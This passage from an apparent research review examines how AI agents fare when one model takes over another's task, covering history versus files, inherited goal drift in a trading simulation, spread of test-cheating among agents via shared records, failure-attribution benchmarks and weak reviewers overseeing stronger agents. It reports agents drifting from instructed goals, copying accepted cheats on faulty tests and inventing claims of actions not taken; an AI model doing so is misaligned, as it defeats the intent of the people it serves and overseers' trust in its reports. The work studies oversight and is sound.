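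The files always stayed as the first model had left them. The successor also received one of the following:

- the full history of the run
- a summary by the predecessor
- a summary that the successor wrote itself after reading the full history
- no history, only a message that a previous agent had worked on the task and that its changes were still in the files

Ganz and colleagues tested seven switch points, four kinds of record and two directions of handover, which make 56 combinations. Adding each model working alone gives 58 configurations per pair, and there were 58,000 runs in all. No handover took place if the first model finished before the switch point, so they compared the four kinds of record only on tasks where a handover had happened with every kind.

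Their main measure, quality recovery, is the share of the stronger model's advantage that survives the handover:

quality recovery = 100 × (handover − weaker model alone) / (stronger model alone − weaker model alone)

Each term is the percentage of tasks solved. A quality recovery of 0 percent means the handover did no better than the weaker model alone, and 100 percent means it did as well as the stronger one. When Sol took over from Luna without the history, it solved 79.7 percent of the tasks. On the same tasks, Luna alone solved 58.7 percent and Sol alone 83.7 percent. Quality recovery is (79.7 − 58.7) / (83.7 − 58.7), or 84 percent. With the full history, Sol solved 67.5 percent of the tasks. Recovery was then 36 percent, calculated at each switch point and averaged.

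| What the successor received besides the files | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Predecessor's summary | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Successor's own summary | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| No history | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

The last row has the highest scores when the successor is stronger and the lowest when it is weaker. Dropping the history, rather than passing it on in full, raised the share of tasks solved by 3.1 percentage points for Opus and 12.2 for Sol, but lowered it by 4.7 points for Haiku and 5.6 for Luna. None of these four differences is likely to be due to the choice of tasks. But each model attempted each task only once per configuration, so the study doesn't measure how much the results would vary if the same handover were repeated.

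A weaker successor probably needs the history because it contains reasoning that the successor would struggle to reproduce. Without the history, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps after the switch as it did with Opus's summary, and Luna took twice as many as it did with Sol's. On easy tasks, Haiku did slightly worse with Opus's files and no history than it did alone. A stronger successor loses less without the history because it can work out most of what it needs from the files, and it also avoids picking up the predecessor's mistaken ideas.

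The history seems to have harmed Sol's results by leading it to treat much of Luna's work as settled and stop checking too soon. On average, Luna had taken about 10 steps before the switch. Sol then took about 15 more without the history, close to the 17 it needs for a whole task, but only about 7 with it. Opus took about 27 steps with or without the history, which did it much less harm.

The full history may do harm partly because it looks like the successor's own work. Ganz and colleagues didn't tell the successor that another model had written it. When they added a notice saying so for the Claude pair, quality recovery rose from 48 to 55 percent, still short of the 64 percent without any history. They didn't try the notice with the GPT pair, where the history did more damage.

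### When starting again is the better choice

Ganz and colleagues also worked out what would happen if the stronger model discarded both the history and the files. For this restart comparison, they took the stronger model's result on the same task from a clean start and added the cost of the weaker model's abandoned work, so they didn't need new runs.

| Stronger model takes over | Tasks solved, Claude | Cost per task, Claude | Tasks solved, GPT | Cost per task, GPT |
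|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues with the full history | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Continues with only the files | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Starts again | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

For the Claude pair, starting again was cheaper and more successful than continuing with the full history. Even letting Haiku finish its attempt and then running Opus from the beginning would have cost only $1.12. Resending the full history made each of Opus's steps cost 2.2 times as much as with Haiku's summary. For the GPT pair, starting again cost 15 cents more per task than continuing with the full history but raised the share of tasks solved by 16 percentage points.

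The table also helps separate the harm done by the files from the harm done by the history. Opus's solve rate fell 6.8 points when it inherited Haiku's files, and another 3.2 points when it inherited the history as well. For Sol, the files accounted for 4 points and the history for 12.2. So the work itself can still mislead a successor who refuses to read the history. The files may have done somewhat less harm than these figures suggest, though. Runs had a limit of 150 steps, and if Haiku's steps counted towards it, Opus may sometimes have run out.

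Restarting was attractive here partly because the tasks were short. Opus needed only about 31 steps for a whole task, so little was lost by discarding Haiku's work. On the hardest tasks, handing over a summary or only the files cost less than using Opus throughout and still recovered 65 to 74 percent of its advantage. This result is tentative because there were only about 24 hard tasks at each switch point, but inherited work probably becomes more valuable as it becomes more expensive to redo.

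A restart also helps only a successor who can do the job alone. A weaker successor who restarts loses the stronger model's progress. Haiku solved 54.6 percent of the tasks alone but 65.6 percent when it continued Opus's work with the full history, and Luna improved from 63.6 to 81 percent in the same way. A person who takes over from a more capable agent would probably also do better by continuing its work than by restarting.

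### Inheriting a departure from the goal

A history can also change what a successor tries to achieve. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using a stock-trading simulation that Arike and colleagues had built the year before. An agent manages a fictional hedge fund's investments under standing instructions to maximise profit. Stakeholders send it messages pressing it to reduce emissions instead, and praise it if it gives in. No investment in the simulation serves both goals.

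The researchers measured how far an agent had drifted from its goal by looking at where the fund's money was:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money serving the goal − money serving the other goal) / total budget

Suppose the $10 million fund has $7 million in the profitable stocks and $3 million in the low-emission ones. The drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.3. An agent that puts everything into the profitable stocks scores 0, and one that puts everything into the low-emission stocks scores 1.

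Only GPT-4o mini, the oldest model in the study, drifted noticeably when it worked alone for 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had the other models continue one of its drifted runs for 10 steps, with 10 random variations of the stocks and messages. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

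In a harder version, the agent had to favour low emissions until it reached a threshold and then switch to profit. GPT-4o mini ran for 10 steps past the threshold before another model took over. In the longest of these simulations, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift. Most other models put new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited.

Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the instructions explicitly told the agent to use its whole budget, including the money already invested. But their score doesn't distinguish a successor that adopts the wrong goal from one that pursues the right goal but leaves old investments in place. Separating these mistakes would require giving some successors the investments without the history. The study didn't do this, so it can't show how much of the drift came from reading GPT-4o mini's messages.

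All the successors in the first test also continued the same drifted run, so the results could differ with another history. The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency department with five random variations. The agent's instructions were to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, but it was under pressure to treat the sickest first. When models took over from a drifted run under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift. The sorting task was simpler, which may explain the weaker effect, but some models may also have had existing preferences about which patients to treat first.

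Nobody seems to have repeated these takeovers with the models of late 2026. The closest newer evidence is Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which studies cheating in teams of agents. The agents got programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules, and they could read a shared record of their teammates' solutions. Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 4 percent cheated when the record contained only honest work, compared with 94 percent when it contained a cheat marked as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

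These agents were teammates with their own copy of the problem and did not continue another agent's run. Still, the experiment shows that a recent model can behave well alone but badly after reading someone else's work. It is too early to say which developers' models resist this influence best. GPT models resisted the drift in the trading simulation but copied the cheats here, and Vaid cites another study in which the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

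### Anchoring, imitation and long input

A successor might go wrong because it accepts its predecessor's mistaken conclusion and builds on it, an error psychologists call anchoring. Or it might imitate how the predecessor worked, even on a new question where the old conclusions don't apply. The history might also be too long for the model to use well, whatever it contains.

Length is the least convincing explanation for the reversal that Ganz and colleagues found. If long input were the main problem, a strong model's history should also have harmed the weaker successor. This argument is not decisive for the Claude pair, because Haiku's histories were much longer than Opus's (66 steps against 23 at the latest switch point on medium tasks). But in the GPT pair, the stronger model's histories were longer, at 15 steps against 11, and the reversal still appeared.

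A direct test would compare a real history with meaningless filler of the same length. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ContextEcho* to study how coding sessions affect a model's tone. They interrupted copies of a long session and asked an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model liked best. After the real session, 17 of 23 models answered noticeably less like an assistant than after filler with the same length and structure, so the content mattered as well as the length. However, text from an unrelated session had a similar effect, so the models may not have been responding to anything specific to the work at hand. Tone is also a poor guide to whether a successor will pursue the right goal.

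The evidence for anchoring is better, though it comes from models that continue their own reasoning. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers took a correct first step in a model's reasoning, changed only that step's conclusion, and had the model continue from the word "Alternatively", a cue to reconsider. The model's accuracy still dropped substantially.

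In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), researchers took a small Qwen model's failed attempts at competition mathematics, cut each one at ten points, and had the model continue 16 times from each point. The model often succeeded from the early cuts, but its success rate fell sharply at some point and stayed low. Some decline was inevitable because the researchers used only failed attempts, and the last cuts came close to the wrong answer. The handovers show a similar pattern, although they were not limited to failed runs. When a stronger model took over with the full history, quality recovery fell from 57 percent for early switches to 39 percent for late ones in the Claude pair, and from 44 to 30 percent in the GPT pair.

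According to *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), AI agents also tend to copy their own earlier responses as if these were examples to follow, and longer histories strengthen this tendency even though they contain more useful feedback. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same tendency when the history comes from a different model. Each agent did a series of related tasks, such as buying several products that had to be compatible and fit a budget, and the model changed between tasks.

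The researchers compared the successor's habits with how each model behaved when it worked through the whole series alone. Suppose one model normally uses four words in a product search and another uses ten. If the first uses seven after inheriting the second's history, it has moved halfway, a score of 0.5. In the shopping tasks, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters normally mentioned budgets and checks more often than one with 4 billion. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it mentioned them barely more often than the smaller model did. The larger model's history also influenced the smaller model, which in one example found the right product because it had picked up the larger model's habit of making more detailed searches.

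Choi and colleagues then kept only the pairs of runs in which both predecessors had succeeded and failed at exactly the same earlier tasks. Successors still tended to do better after a stronger model and worse after a weaker one. The number of inherited failures therefore can't fully explain the effect, and simple anchoring on wrong results is a less likely cause here. But histories with the same successes and failures can still differ in other ways, such as how much useful information they contain.

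They also tried removing the written reasoning from the history while keeping the actions and their results. This reduced imitation considerably but barely helped the stronger models that took over from the small one. The larger Qwen model's score rose only from 23.7 to 25.3 percent, and a DeepSeek model's fell from 38.6 to 38.2. Either the copied habits did little harm, or removing the reasoning also removed information that the successor needed. Both models scored higher with summaries, at 29.9 and 43.8 percent, but still did worse than when they did every task themselves.

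The clearest sign of imitation comes from one of Vaid's experiments, in which agents moved on to a new problem whose record was empty. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 percent cheated on the new one, compared with 32 percent of those that had started the first problem with an empty record. The new problem had a different answer, so the agents could not have been anchored to the old one. Much less of the habit carried over when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes instead of the full conversation. In that case, 39 percent cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32 percent if it had started with an empty record.

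Approval also affected how often the agents copied a cheat. They copied it less often if the record showed that an audit had reversed its acceptance, though 68 percent still did. This is worrying for handovers because a predecessor's notes often record that something has passed its tests or been accepted, and a successor may take this as permission to continue in the same way.

Anchoring and imitation probably both contribute, but nobody has measured how much each does. An experiment could separate them by giving successors one history with careful methods but a wrong conclusion, and another with careless methods but a correct conclusion.

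### Why more history helped in other studies

These results seem hard to reconcile with *Handoff Debt*, where the full history was usually the most useful record, but the experiments differ in several ways.

| Experiment | Predecessor | Inherited work | Effect of the full history on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| KC and Budathoki | About as strong as the successor | The beginning of a coding attempt, already solved in a third of cases | 6 to 15 points higher than with only the files |
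| Letta | Much weaker | A complete, failed attempt | Lower than with a summary or only the files |
| Ganz and colleagues | Weaker | Part of a coding attempt | 3 to 12 points lower than with only the files |
| Ganz and colleagues | Stronger | Part of a coding attempt | 5 to 6 points higher than with only the files |
| Choi and colleagues | Weaker | A series of earlier tasks | 5 to 6 points lower than with summaries |
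| Choi and colleagues | Stronger | A series of earlier tasks | 11 to 14 points higher than with summaries |

The predecessor's strength explains much of the disagreement. The full history hurt when it came from a weaker model and helped when it came from a stronger or roughly equal one. The details of *Handoff Debt* also fit this pattern, since Devstral, which solved the fewest tasks with only the files, gained the most from reading Qwen's history.

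The history's value also depends on whether the successor can find the same information elsewhere. In a coding task, the files contain most of the predecessor's results, but in web research the results may exist only in the history. Ganz and colleagues had Sol take over Luna's searches on 200 difficult research questions, with the full history each time. Quality recovery was 96 percent, compared with 36 percent in coding, and Sol needed about three fewer steps than when it started from the beginning. Restarting would still have been cheaper and slightly more successful. The researchers didn't try leaving out the history in these tasks, so a good summary might have done just as well.

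Which model should finish a task can depend on when information arrives. In another experiment by Ganz and colleagues, users revealed their requirements one at a time. With the Claude pair, quality recovery was 86 percent when the stronger model took over and 31 percent when the weaker one did. Neither model could complete the task before the last requirement arrived, so it helped to have the stronger model at the end.

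Longer runs give a weak predecessor more time to go wrong. This may help explain why the late switches went worse for stronger successors, and why the short histories in *Handoff Debt* were safer to use. None of these experiments lasted for days. In a run that long, the full history might no longer fit into the context window.

Measuring only the effort a record saves can hide the harm it does. KC and Budathoki emphasised this measure, and the full history also saved effort when Sol took over from Luna. The two models needed 17 steps in total with the history and 25 without it, but they solved far fewer tasks with it. The successors in *Handoff Debt* may have avoided this drop because, unlike Sol, they had instructions to check the record against the files. Neither study tested such an instruction separately.

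### What a fresh overseer gains and loses from the record

An overseer who reads the whole record knows what the predecessor tried and why, but may also adopt its assumptions, much as doctors can adopt a colleague's diagnosis. One who ignores the record is more independent but may not understand the work well enough to judge it. Independence seems to matter more when the overseer is stronger than the predecessor, at least in coding, while knowledge of the work matters more when the overseer is weaker.

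These results seem to favour giving the history to a person who takes over from a highly capable agent. But Haiku and the small Qwen model did better because they followed a stronger predecessor, and finishing a task by following an agent is different from overseeing it. If the stronger model had made a serious mistake or pursued the wrong goal, they might well have followed it anyway. Neither study tested this by planting faults in the stronger model's work. So when a weaker successor succeeds more often with the history, it could be because it understands the earlier work better or just because it trusts that work more.

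Choi and colleagues propose a compromise for jobs that pass back and forth between two models. When the stronger model takes over, the software summarises the weaker model's work but keeps the stronger model's own history word for word. In all 16 combinations of models, tasks and starting order that they tested, this gave better results than passing on everything. However, the method requires knowing in advance whose work deserves to be copied. An overseer usually doesn't know this, because the purpose of overseeing is to find out whether the predecessor's work deserves trust.

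Even without that knowledge, the successor could inspect the files and write down what seems wrong before opening the predecessor's notes, as incoming staff in some control rooms study the logs before talking to the person leaving. The successor would then have an independent judgement to compare with the record, although the files could still be misleading. None of these experiments varied the reading order, so nobody knows how much independence reading the files first would preserve, or whether a weaker successor could form a useful judgement without the history.

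## Finding the step where a recorded run went wrong

A successor reading the predecessor's record needs to find the mistakes in it. Researchers study a narrower version of this task, called failure attribution. An auditor, usually a language model, gets the trajectory of a failed run and has to name the agent responsible and the decisive step.

### What makes a step decisive

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake decisive if correcting it and working correctly from there on would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several such mistakes, they count only the earliest.

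Suppose a team of agents has to find the cheapest gym in a town. One agent misspells a street name at step 3 and corrects it at step 4. Another reads last year's price list at step 9, and the team reports the wrong gym at step 20. Step 9 is decisive, because the misspelling did no lasting harm and the wrong final report resulted from the old prices.

For Zhang and colleagues' Who&When collection, three specialists read the records of 184 failed runs and labeled where each one went wrong. This took 84 hours, almost half an hour per run. The specialists were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their initial labels and settled those cases by discussion. Zhang and colleagues did not rerun any tasks to check what a correction would have changed.

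### How scores have changed since 2025

Early results were poor. With GPT-4o as the auditor, the best methods identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of the Who&When runs and the right step in 14.2 percent. On runs of more than 90 steps, hardly any answers gave the right step.

The other early benchmark, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), was harder still. Auditors had to find and classify every error in a trajectory. The 148 trajectories contained 841 errors, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 percent for getting both the location and the type right. Some trajectories were too long for any of the models to read in full. Nobody seems to have published TRAIL scores for newer models.

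Scores on Who&When have risen a lot. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 126 of the shorter Who&When runs. GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 45.2 percent of them, compared with 11.9 percent for random guessing. GPT-4o had scored about 13 percent on runs of this kind with much the same prompt. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did little better than GPT-5.5, scoring between 45 and 50 percent. Some of the remaining misses may be reasonable answers where the label is debatable.

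These runs have at most ten steps, so the scores reveal little about multiday projects.

### Adding a cause and a repair

A successor also needs to know what went wrong at the faulty step and what to do about it. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SearchAuditBench, a benchmark that covers both of these tasks as well as finding the step. It contains 1,243 failed web searches by eight models, with an average of 73 messages each. The auditor gets the question, the wrong answer and the full trajectory, but not the correct answer or access to the web.

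In one run, the agent was asked for the smallest cube that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. (No such cube exists, by Fermat's Last Theorem.) The agent considered 1729, which has two such sums, and ruled it out because it isn't a cube. It later answered 1729 anyway. From six possible causes, the annotators chose "constraint neglect", which means accepting an answer that breaks a condition in the question.

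An audit passes only if the step falls within a short span that the annotator considered acceptable, the cause matches, and the repair meets every one of the three to five requirements written for that run. With a single prompt, GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 38 percent of the runs and passed the audit in 27 percent.

Liang and colleagues raised these figures to 45 and 32 percent with a procedure called SearchAuditor. The same model audits the run three times: once as a whole, once by tracing unmet conditions back from the question, and once by following the steps in order. It then compares the three reports with the recorded run and chooses a diagnosis. Diagnosis was the main difficulty. The diagnosed step and cause were both acceptable in 38 percent of the runs, and 85 percent of the repairs in those runs passed.

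Only one person labelled each run in the benchmark, after seeing suggestions from Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody knows how often a second person would have chosen the same step. The researchers also left out runs in which no single error stood out, and a successor may well inherit such a run.

In a further experiment, which does not depend on these labels, Liang and colleagues took failed runs on new questions and cut each one at the step the auditor had blamed. They then added the auditor's advice, let the original agent continue, and compared the results with those of a fresh start.

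| What the agent received | Kimi-K2.6 runs repaired (of 213) | Quest-35B runs repaired (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh start without advice | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| SearchAuditor's step, with only a hint to reconsider | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Step and repair from a single prompt | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Step and repair from SearchAuditor | 17.4% | 10.3% |

Continuing from the blamed step clearly beat starting again only when the advice came from SearchAuditor. GPT-5.5 wrote the advice in both of the last two rows, so help from a strong model can't by itself explain the gain. With a weaker diagnosis, the agent probably kept following the reasoning that had misled it. Even the best advice left more than four out of five runs unrepaired.

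The benchmark also gives a successor some idea of where to look. Nearly half of the decisive errors came in the last third of the run, much later than in the 95 failed runs described earlier, so a successor who checked only the early steps would miss many of them. In a quarter of the failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in text the agent had already retrieved.

### When a failure could first have been caught

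Someone who takes over halfway through a run cannot use evidence that appears only at the end. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested auditors before, during and after runs, with different questions and data at each stage.

Before a run, an auditor can see only the agent's instructions, tools and permissions. A language model asked to identify permissions the agent didn't need scored 0.70 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. This was somewhat better than the 0.60 scored by a rule that flagged every permission.

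The auditor had to predict failure from the first quarter, half or three quarters of a run. On 376 coding runs, a statistical model that used the links between steps scored about 0.74 after the first quarter, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a model that used only the size of the run so far scored about 0.79, because failed runs in this collection tended to be shorter.

This is less useful than it sounds, because a quarter means a quarter of the run's eventual length, which someone watching a live run doesn't know. The size of the first quarter therefore also reveals how long the whole run will be. On 660 customer service runs, no method reached 0.70 even with the complete trajectory. These methods used counts and links between steps, and a language model that reads the text might notice problems earlier. For now, the benchmark doesn't show how soon an attentive overseer could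 catch a typical failure.

### When the labels give away the answer

Because labelling real failures is slow and open to dispute, some researchers plant errors instead. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro, the successor to Who&When, was built by inserting an error into successful runs and keeping only those that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the faulty step is known.

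Very simple methods can score well on this collection. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program to score each step from its words and word fragments. It identified the exact step where the run went wrong in 91 percent of the 6,257 text-only runs. The same method was right in only 27 percent of cases when trained and tested on 218 natural failures from the TraceElephant collection. The TraceElephant runs are over four times as long and provide far fewer training examples, which could explain part of the gap.

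*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, October 2026) suggests another explanation. It examined whether someone could predict the faulty step without checking it against the rest of the run. One group of runs in Who&When Pro comes from an agent that plays a text-based household game. In one of these runs, the agent says a book is ready to be put away, although an earlier step shows that it never found the book. Spotting this error should require comparing the two steps.

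Yet a simple classifier that read each step separately found the planted error in all 311 of these runs. In another group of 3,276 runs, it found 95 percent of the errors. GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 5, which read the whole trajectory, found only 56 to 59 percent of the errors in the household game.

The way the makers planted the errors left an even simpler clue in the game. They added an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then let the run continue, but the later steps contain no written reasoning. A reader can therefore find the planted error in 310 of the 311 runs by choosing the last step with written reasoning, without reading that reasoning.

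Clues like these inflate scores because an auditor can learn to recognise where somebody inserted an error, which doesn't help it find errors that arose on their own. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the labels from the game, and both scored at least 99.7 percent. When they filled in the missing reasoning after the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points. High scores therefore deserve much more suspicion when a model was trained on the benchmark's own labels.

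The audit doesn't establish how the classifier identified the planted steps. It may have detected traces of the insertion, or the steps may contain mistakes so obvious that a careful reader would notice them without seeing the rest of the run. Either way, a high score doesn't show that an auditor can compare steps.

A third collection, AFTraj, contains both planted and natural failures. The table shows how often two auditors named the right point in its runs.

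| Auditor | Planted errors (108) | Natural failures (55) | All (163) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier that reads one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1, which reads everything so far | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

GPT-4.1 did far better on natural failures, which are mostly what a successor has to deal with. This difference isn't visible in the last column, where the two look equally good. The subject of the tasks may explain some of the difference, since none of the natural failures came from coding tasks.

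Such clues can also come from sources other than planted errors. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that in one set of customer service runs, always blaming the last step is right 96 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues found a similar flaw in their own data. In one of their six sources, the permission an agent needed was always listed first, so a rule that flagged every later permission made no mistakes.

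### Counting alarms on sound runs

An auditor can also look good by finding fault with everything. Mohammadi (2026) tested for this in *trajectory-judge*, using 400 runs of a simulated customer support desk. A fixed script handles each request correctly, which gives 100 clean runs. Software then changes one step of a clean run, for example by issuing a refund without checking that the customer is entitled to it, and replays the rest of the run. The labels follow from how the runs were made, so nobody has to judge which ones are faulty.

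Each faulty run also has a clean original for comparison. The main measure is the share of faulty runs an auditor flags minus the share of clean originals it flags. An auditor that flags both at the same rate scores zero, however many faulty runs it flags.

| Auditor | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Difference between faulty runs and their originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama model (8 billion parameters), told to check each step | 99% | 100% | −1 point |
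| Qwen model (14 billion), shown only the request and final reply | 61% | 33% | 16 points |
| Same Qwen model, shown the full run and told to check each step | 86% | 0% | 83 points |

The last column covers only the 251 faulty runs whose originals were among the 100 clean runs, so it differs slightly from the gap between the other two columns.

The Llama model flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its flags barely distinguished faulty runs from clean ones. A test with only faulty runs would have ranked it first. The Qwen model that saw only the reply flagged 34 to 76 percent of the faults in four categories that leave the reply unchanged. It could not have detected these faults, because it read the same text for the faulty runs as for the clean originals.

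When it checked every step, the Qwen model caught every fault in those four categories, but it rarely noticed when the final reply contained an invented promise. It caught all eight invented promises that used one particular wording, but only one of the 42 others. One faulty reply said that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, although the record showed no cancellation. The model found the steps correct and passed the run.

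These results come from two small models in one artificial setting, and planted faults may again have been easier to find than natural ones. When Mohammadi had the Qwen model run the support desk, a rule-based checker found faults in 13 of 60 runs, and all 13 had stopped too early. The Qwen auditor flagged only six of the 13, though it had caught 44 of 50 planted faults of the same general kind.

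False alarms matter even more when most work is sound. If 5 percent of runs were faulty, about nine in ten alarms from the auditor that saw only the reply would be false. A successor who acted on them would spend most of their time looking for nonexistent faults, and might damage good work trying to fix it.

### What changes when nobody knows whether the run failed

In most of these tests, the auditor is told that the run failed. In Who&When and SearchAuditBench, the auditor only has to decide where and why. A successor who takes over the shop's database gets no warning that the dates are wrong. AFTraj is closer to a real takeover because the auditor reads progressively more of the run and has to say whether a failure has already occurred.

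A run can be recorded as a failure even though the agent made no mistake, so an auditor may look for an error that doesn't exist. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that benchmarks had recorded as failures and found that the agent was not at fault in 15.3 percent of them. Either the checker had rejected a correct result or the task was impossible, as when an agent had to show the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

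The definition of a decisive step also fits a handover badly, because it depends on how the run ends and the run hasn't ended yet. A wrong price at step 9 may ruin the result, or the successor may correct it in time, in which case it never becomes decisive. The successor needs to find every fault that could still do harm, which is closer to the task in TRAIL than to naming a single step.

The record available to the successor also limits what they can find. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), *TraceElephant* reported gains of up to 76.5 percent when auditors could see the agents' inputs and working context as well as their outputs. Many handover records contain much less.

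Researchers could measure how much the warning helps by giving auditors a mix of sound and faulty runs and telling only half the auditors which runs failed. The difference in the number of real faults each group found would show how much today's scores overstate what a successor could do without a warning.

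## Judging whether inherited work is sound

A successor who isn't told whether inherited work is sound can mistakenly accept faulty work or reject sound work. One who knows that the run failed only has to worry about the first mistake. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of mistake among AI reviewers judging the work of stronger coding agents in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*.

### What a weak reviewer sees in a strong agent's work

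The agents, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5, tried to fix reported problems in open-source software. The reviewers were six older or smaller models, from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4.1. A reviewer could accept the agent's patch (a proposed code change), reject it, or answer that it was unsure. A patch counted as sound if it passed the project's official tests.

In 163 of the 411 trajectories, the agent submitted no change, which software can reject without judgement. The other 248 produced patches, of which 129 were sound and 119 were faulty. In 109 of the faulty patches, the agent had left something out, and in the other 10 it had broken something that used to work. Omissions are hard to spot because a patch shows only what the agent changed.

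One omission concerned Django, a Python framework for building websites. A Django query can select records in which some field is empty by setting an option to True, or the other records by setting it to False. The agent had to make Django reject any other value. It added a check that accepts a value only if it is in the list (True, False), and wrote a test for it. The check wrongly accepts the number 1, because Python treats 1 as equal to True, but it is in the right place and looks complete. A reviewer that read the whole trajectory couldn't decide whether to accept this patch.

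Guo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence that a reviewer might get:

- **Testimony** is the agent's own material, such as its summary, its messages and the output of tests it ran.
- **Structured evidence** is material that software has selected and arranged, for example by setting each requirement beside the code that seems to meet it and adding warnings about what might be missing. Nobody has checked whether the warnings are right.
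- **Grounded evidence** comes from a check that the reviewing side ran for itself, such as a test.

A disputed point is called "groundable" if an independent check can settle it. For example, anyone can find out whether Django still accepts the number 1 by running a line of code. Whether the patch "addresses the issue" becomes groundable only once someone turns the question into a check they can run.

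Testimony was a poor basis for a decision. In a preliminary set of 32 Django cases, the Llama model, shown only the patches, accepted all nine that had omissions. When the full trajectory was added, none of the six reviewers achieved its best balance of catches and false alarms, and one Qwen model caught only 17 percent of omissions.

Structured evidence made the reviewers more likely to reject both faulty and sound patches. GPT-4.1 now caught 10 of the 11 faulty submissions in the preliminary set, but it also rejected 18 of the 21 sound patches. One correct patch to a PHP tool shows how this can happen. The software flagged the patch because it changed a test file and contained words from the problem report, such as "array" and "echo". The agent had changed the test file to add two tests, as a careful programmer would.

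A correct hint, however, helped a great deal. Guo and colleagues took 15 correct patches and deleted one branch of the logic from each, leaving code that still ran. When the evidence named the missing branch, GPT-4.1's catch rate rose from 53 to 100 percent and the Llama model's from 7 to 100 percent. Even a very weak reviewer can use the right hint, but the researchers knew what was missing because they had removed it themselves.

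### Official test results as an upper bound

In the main comparison, the reviewers judged 122 trajectories produced by GPT-5.4, 90 faulty and 32 sound. They saw either structured evidence or the official test results. Guo and colleagues had used the preliminary set to decide whether each reviewer would see the unchecked warnings alongside the test results.

| Reviewer | Structured evidence: faulty work caught | Structured evidence: sound work rejected | Official results: faulty work caught | Official results: sound work rejected |
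|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 (235 billion) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With only structured evidence, no reviewer's catch rate was more than 10 percentage points above its false alarm rate, and the Llama model rejected sound patches slightly more often than faulty ones. With the official results, five of the six reviewers improved on both rates, and GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 made no mistakes. Larger reviewers weren't consistently better. The Qwen model with 235 billion parameters caught the fewest faults with only structured evidence.

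To get these good results, the reviewers only had to repeat an answer they were given. Their instructions were to reject a patch if the relevant official tests had failed, and the same tests determined which patches counted as faulty. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper bound on how well such reviewers could do if they had a decisive check for every patch. Someone taking over an agent's project has no such tests, and would have little need for a reviewer with them.

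Some reviewers still rejected sound patches. The Qwen model with 72 billion parameters rejected nearly half of them, perhaps because it was one of the two that also saw the unchecked warnings. The Llama model rejected the correct PHP patch in all five of its votes. In one vote, it quoted a line showing that the tests had passed, but gave as its reason that they had failed. Guo and colleagues conclude that when a check gives a clear answer, software should act on it directly instead of asking a small model to read it.

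### When the reviewer has to produce the checks

Guo and colleagues then tried to do without the official tests. Their procedure has four steps, and later steps apply only if the earlier ones settle nothing:

1. If the agent changed nothing, the software rejects the submission.
2. If an automatic inspection of the code finds an error that the patch introduced, the software rejects the patch.
3. A language model reads the problem report and the patch and writes a test. The software keeps the test only if it fails on the original code because the requested behaviour is missing. It then runs the test on the patched code, and accepts the patch if the test passes and rejects it if the test fails.
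4. The Llama model reviews the remaining patches and votes five times on each. It can also leave a case undecided.

The third step needs its condition because a test that already passes on the original code can't show whether the patch achieved anything. The second step also needs a filter, because without one the inspection rejected two correct patches for errors that predated the agent's work.

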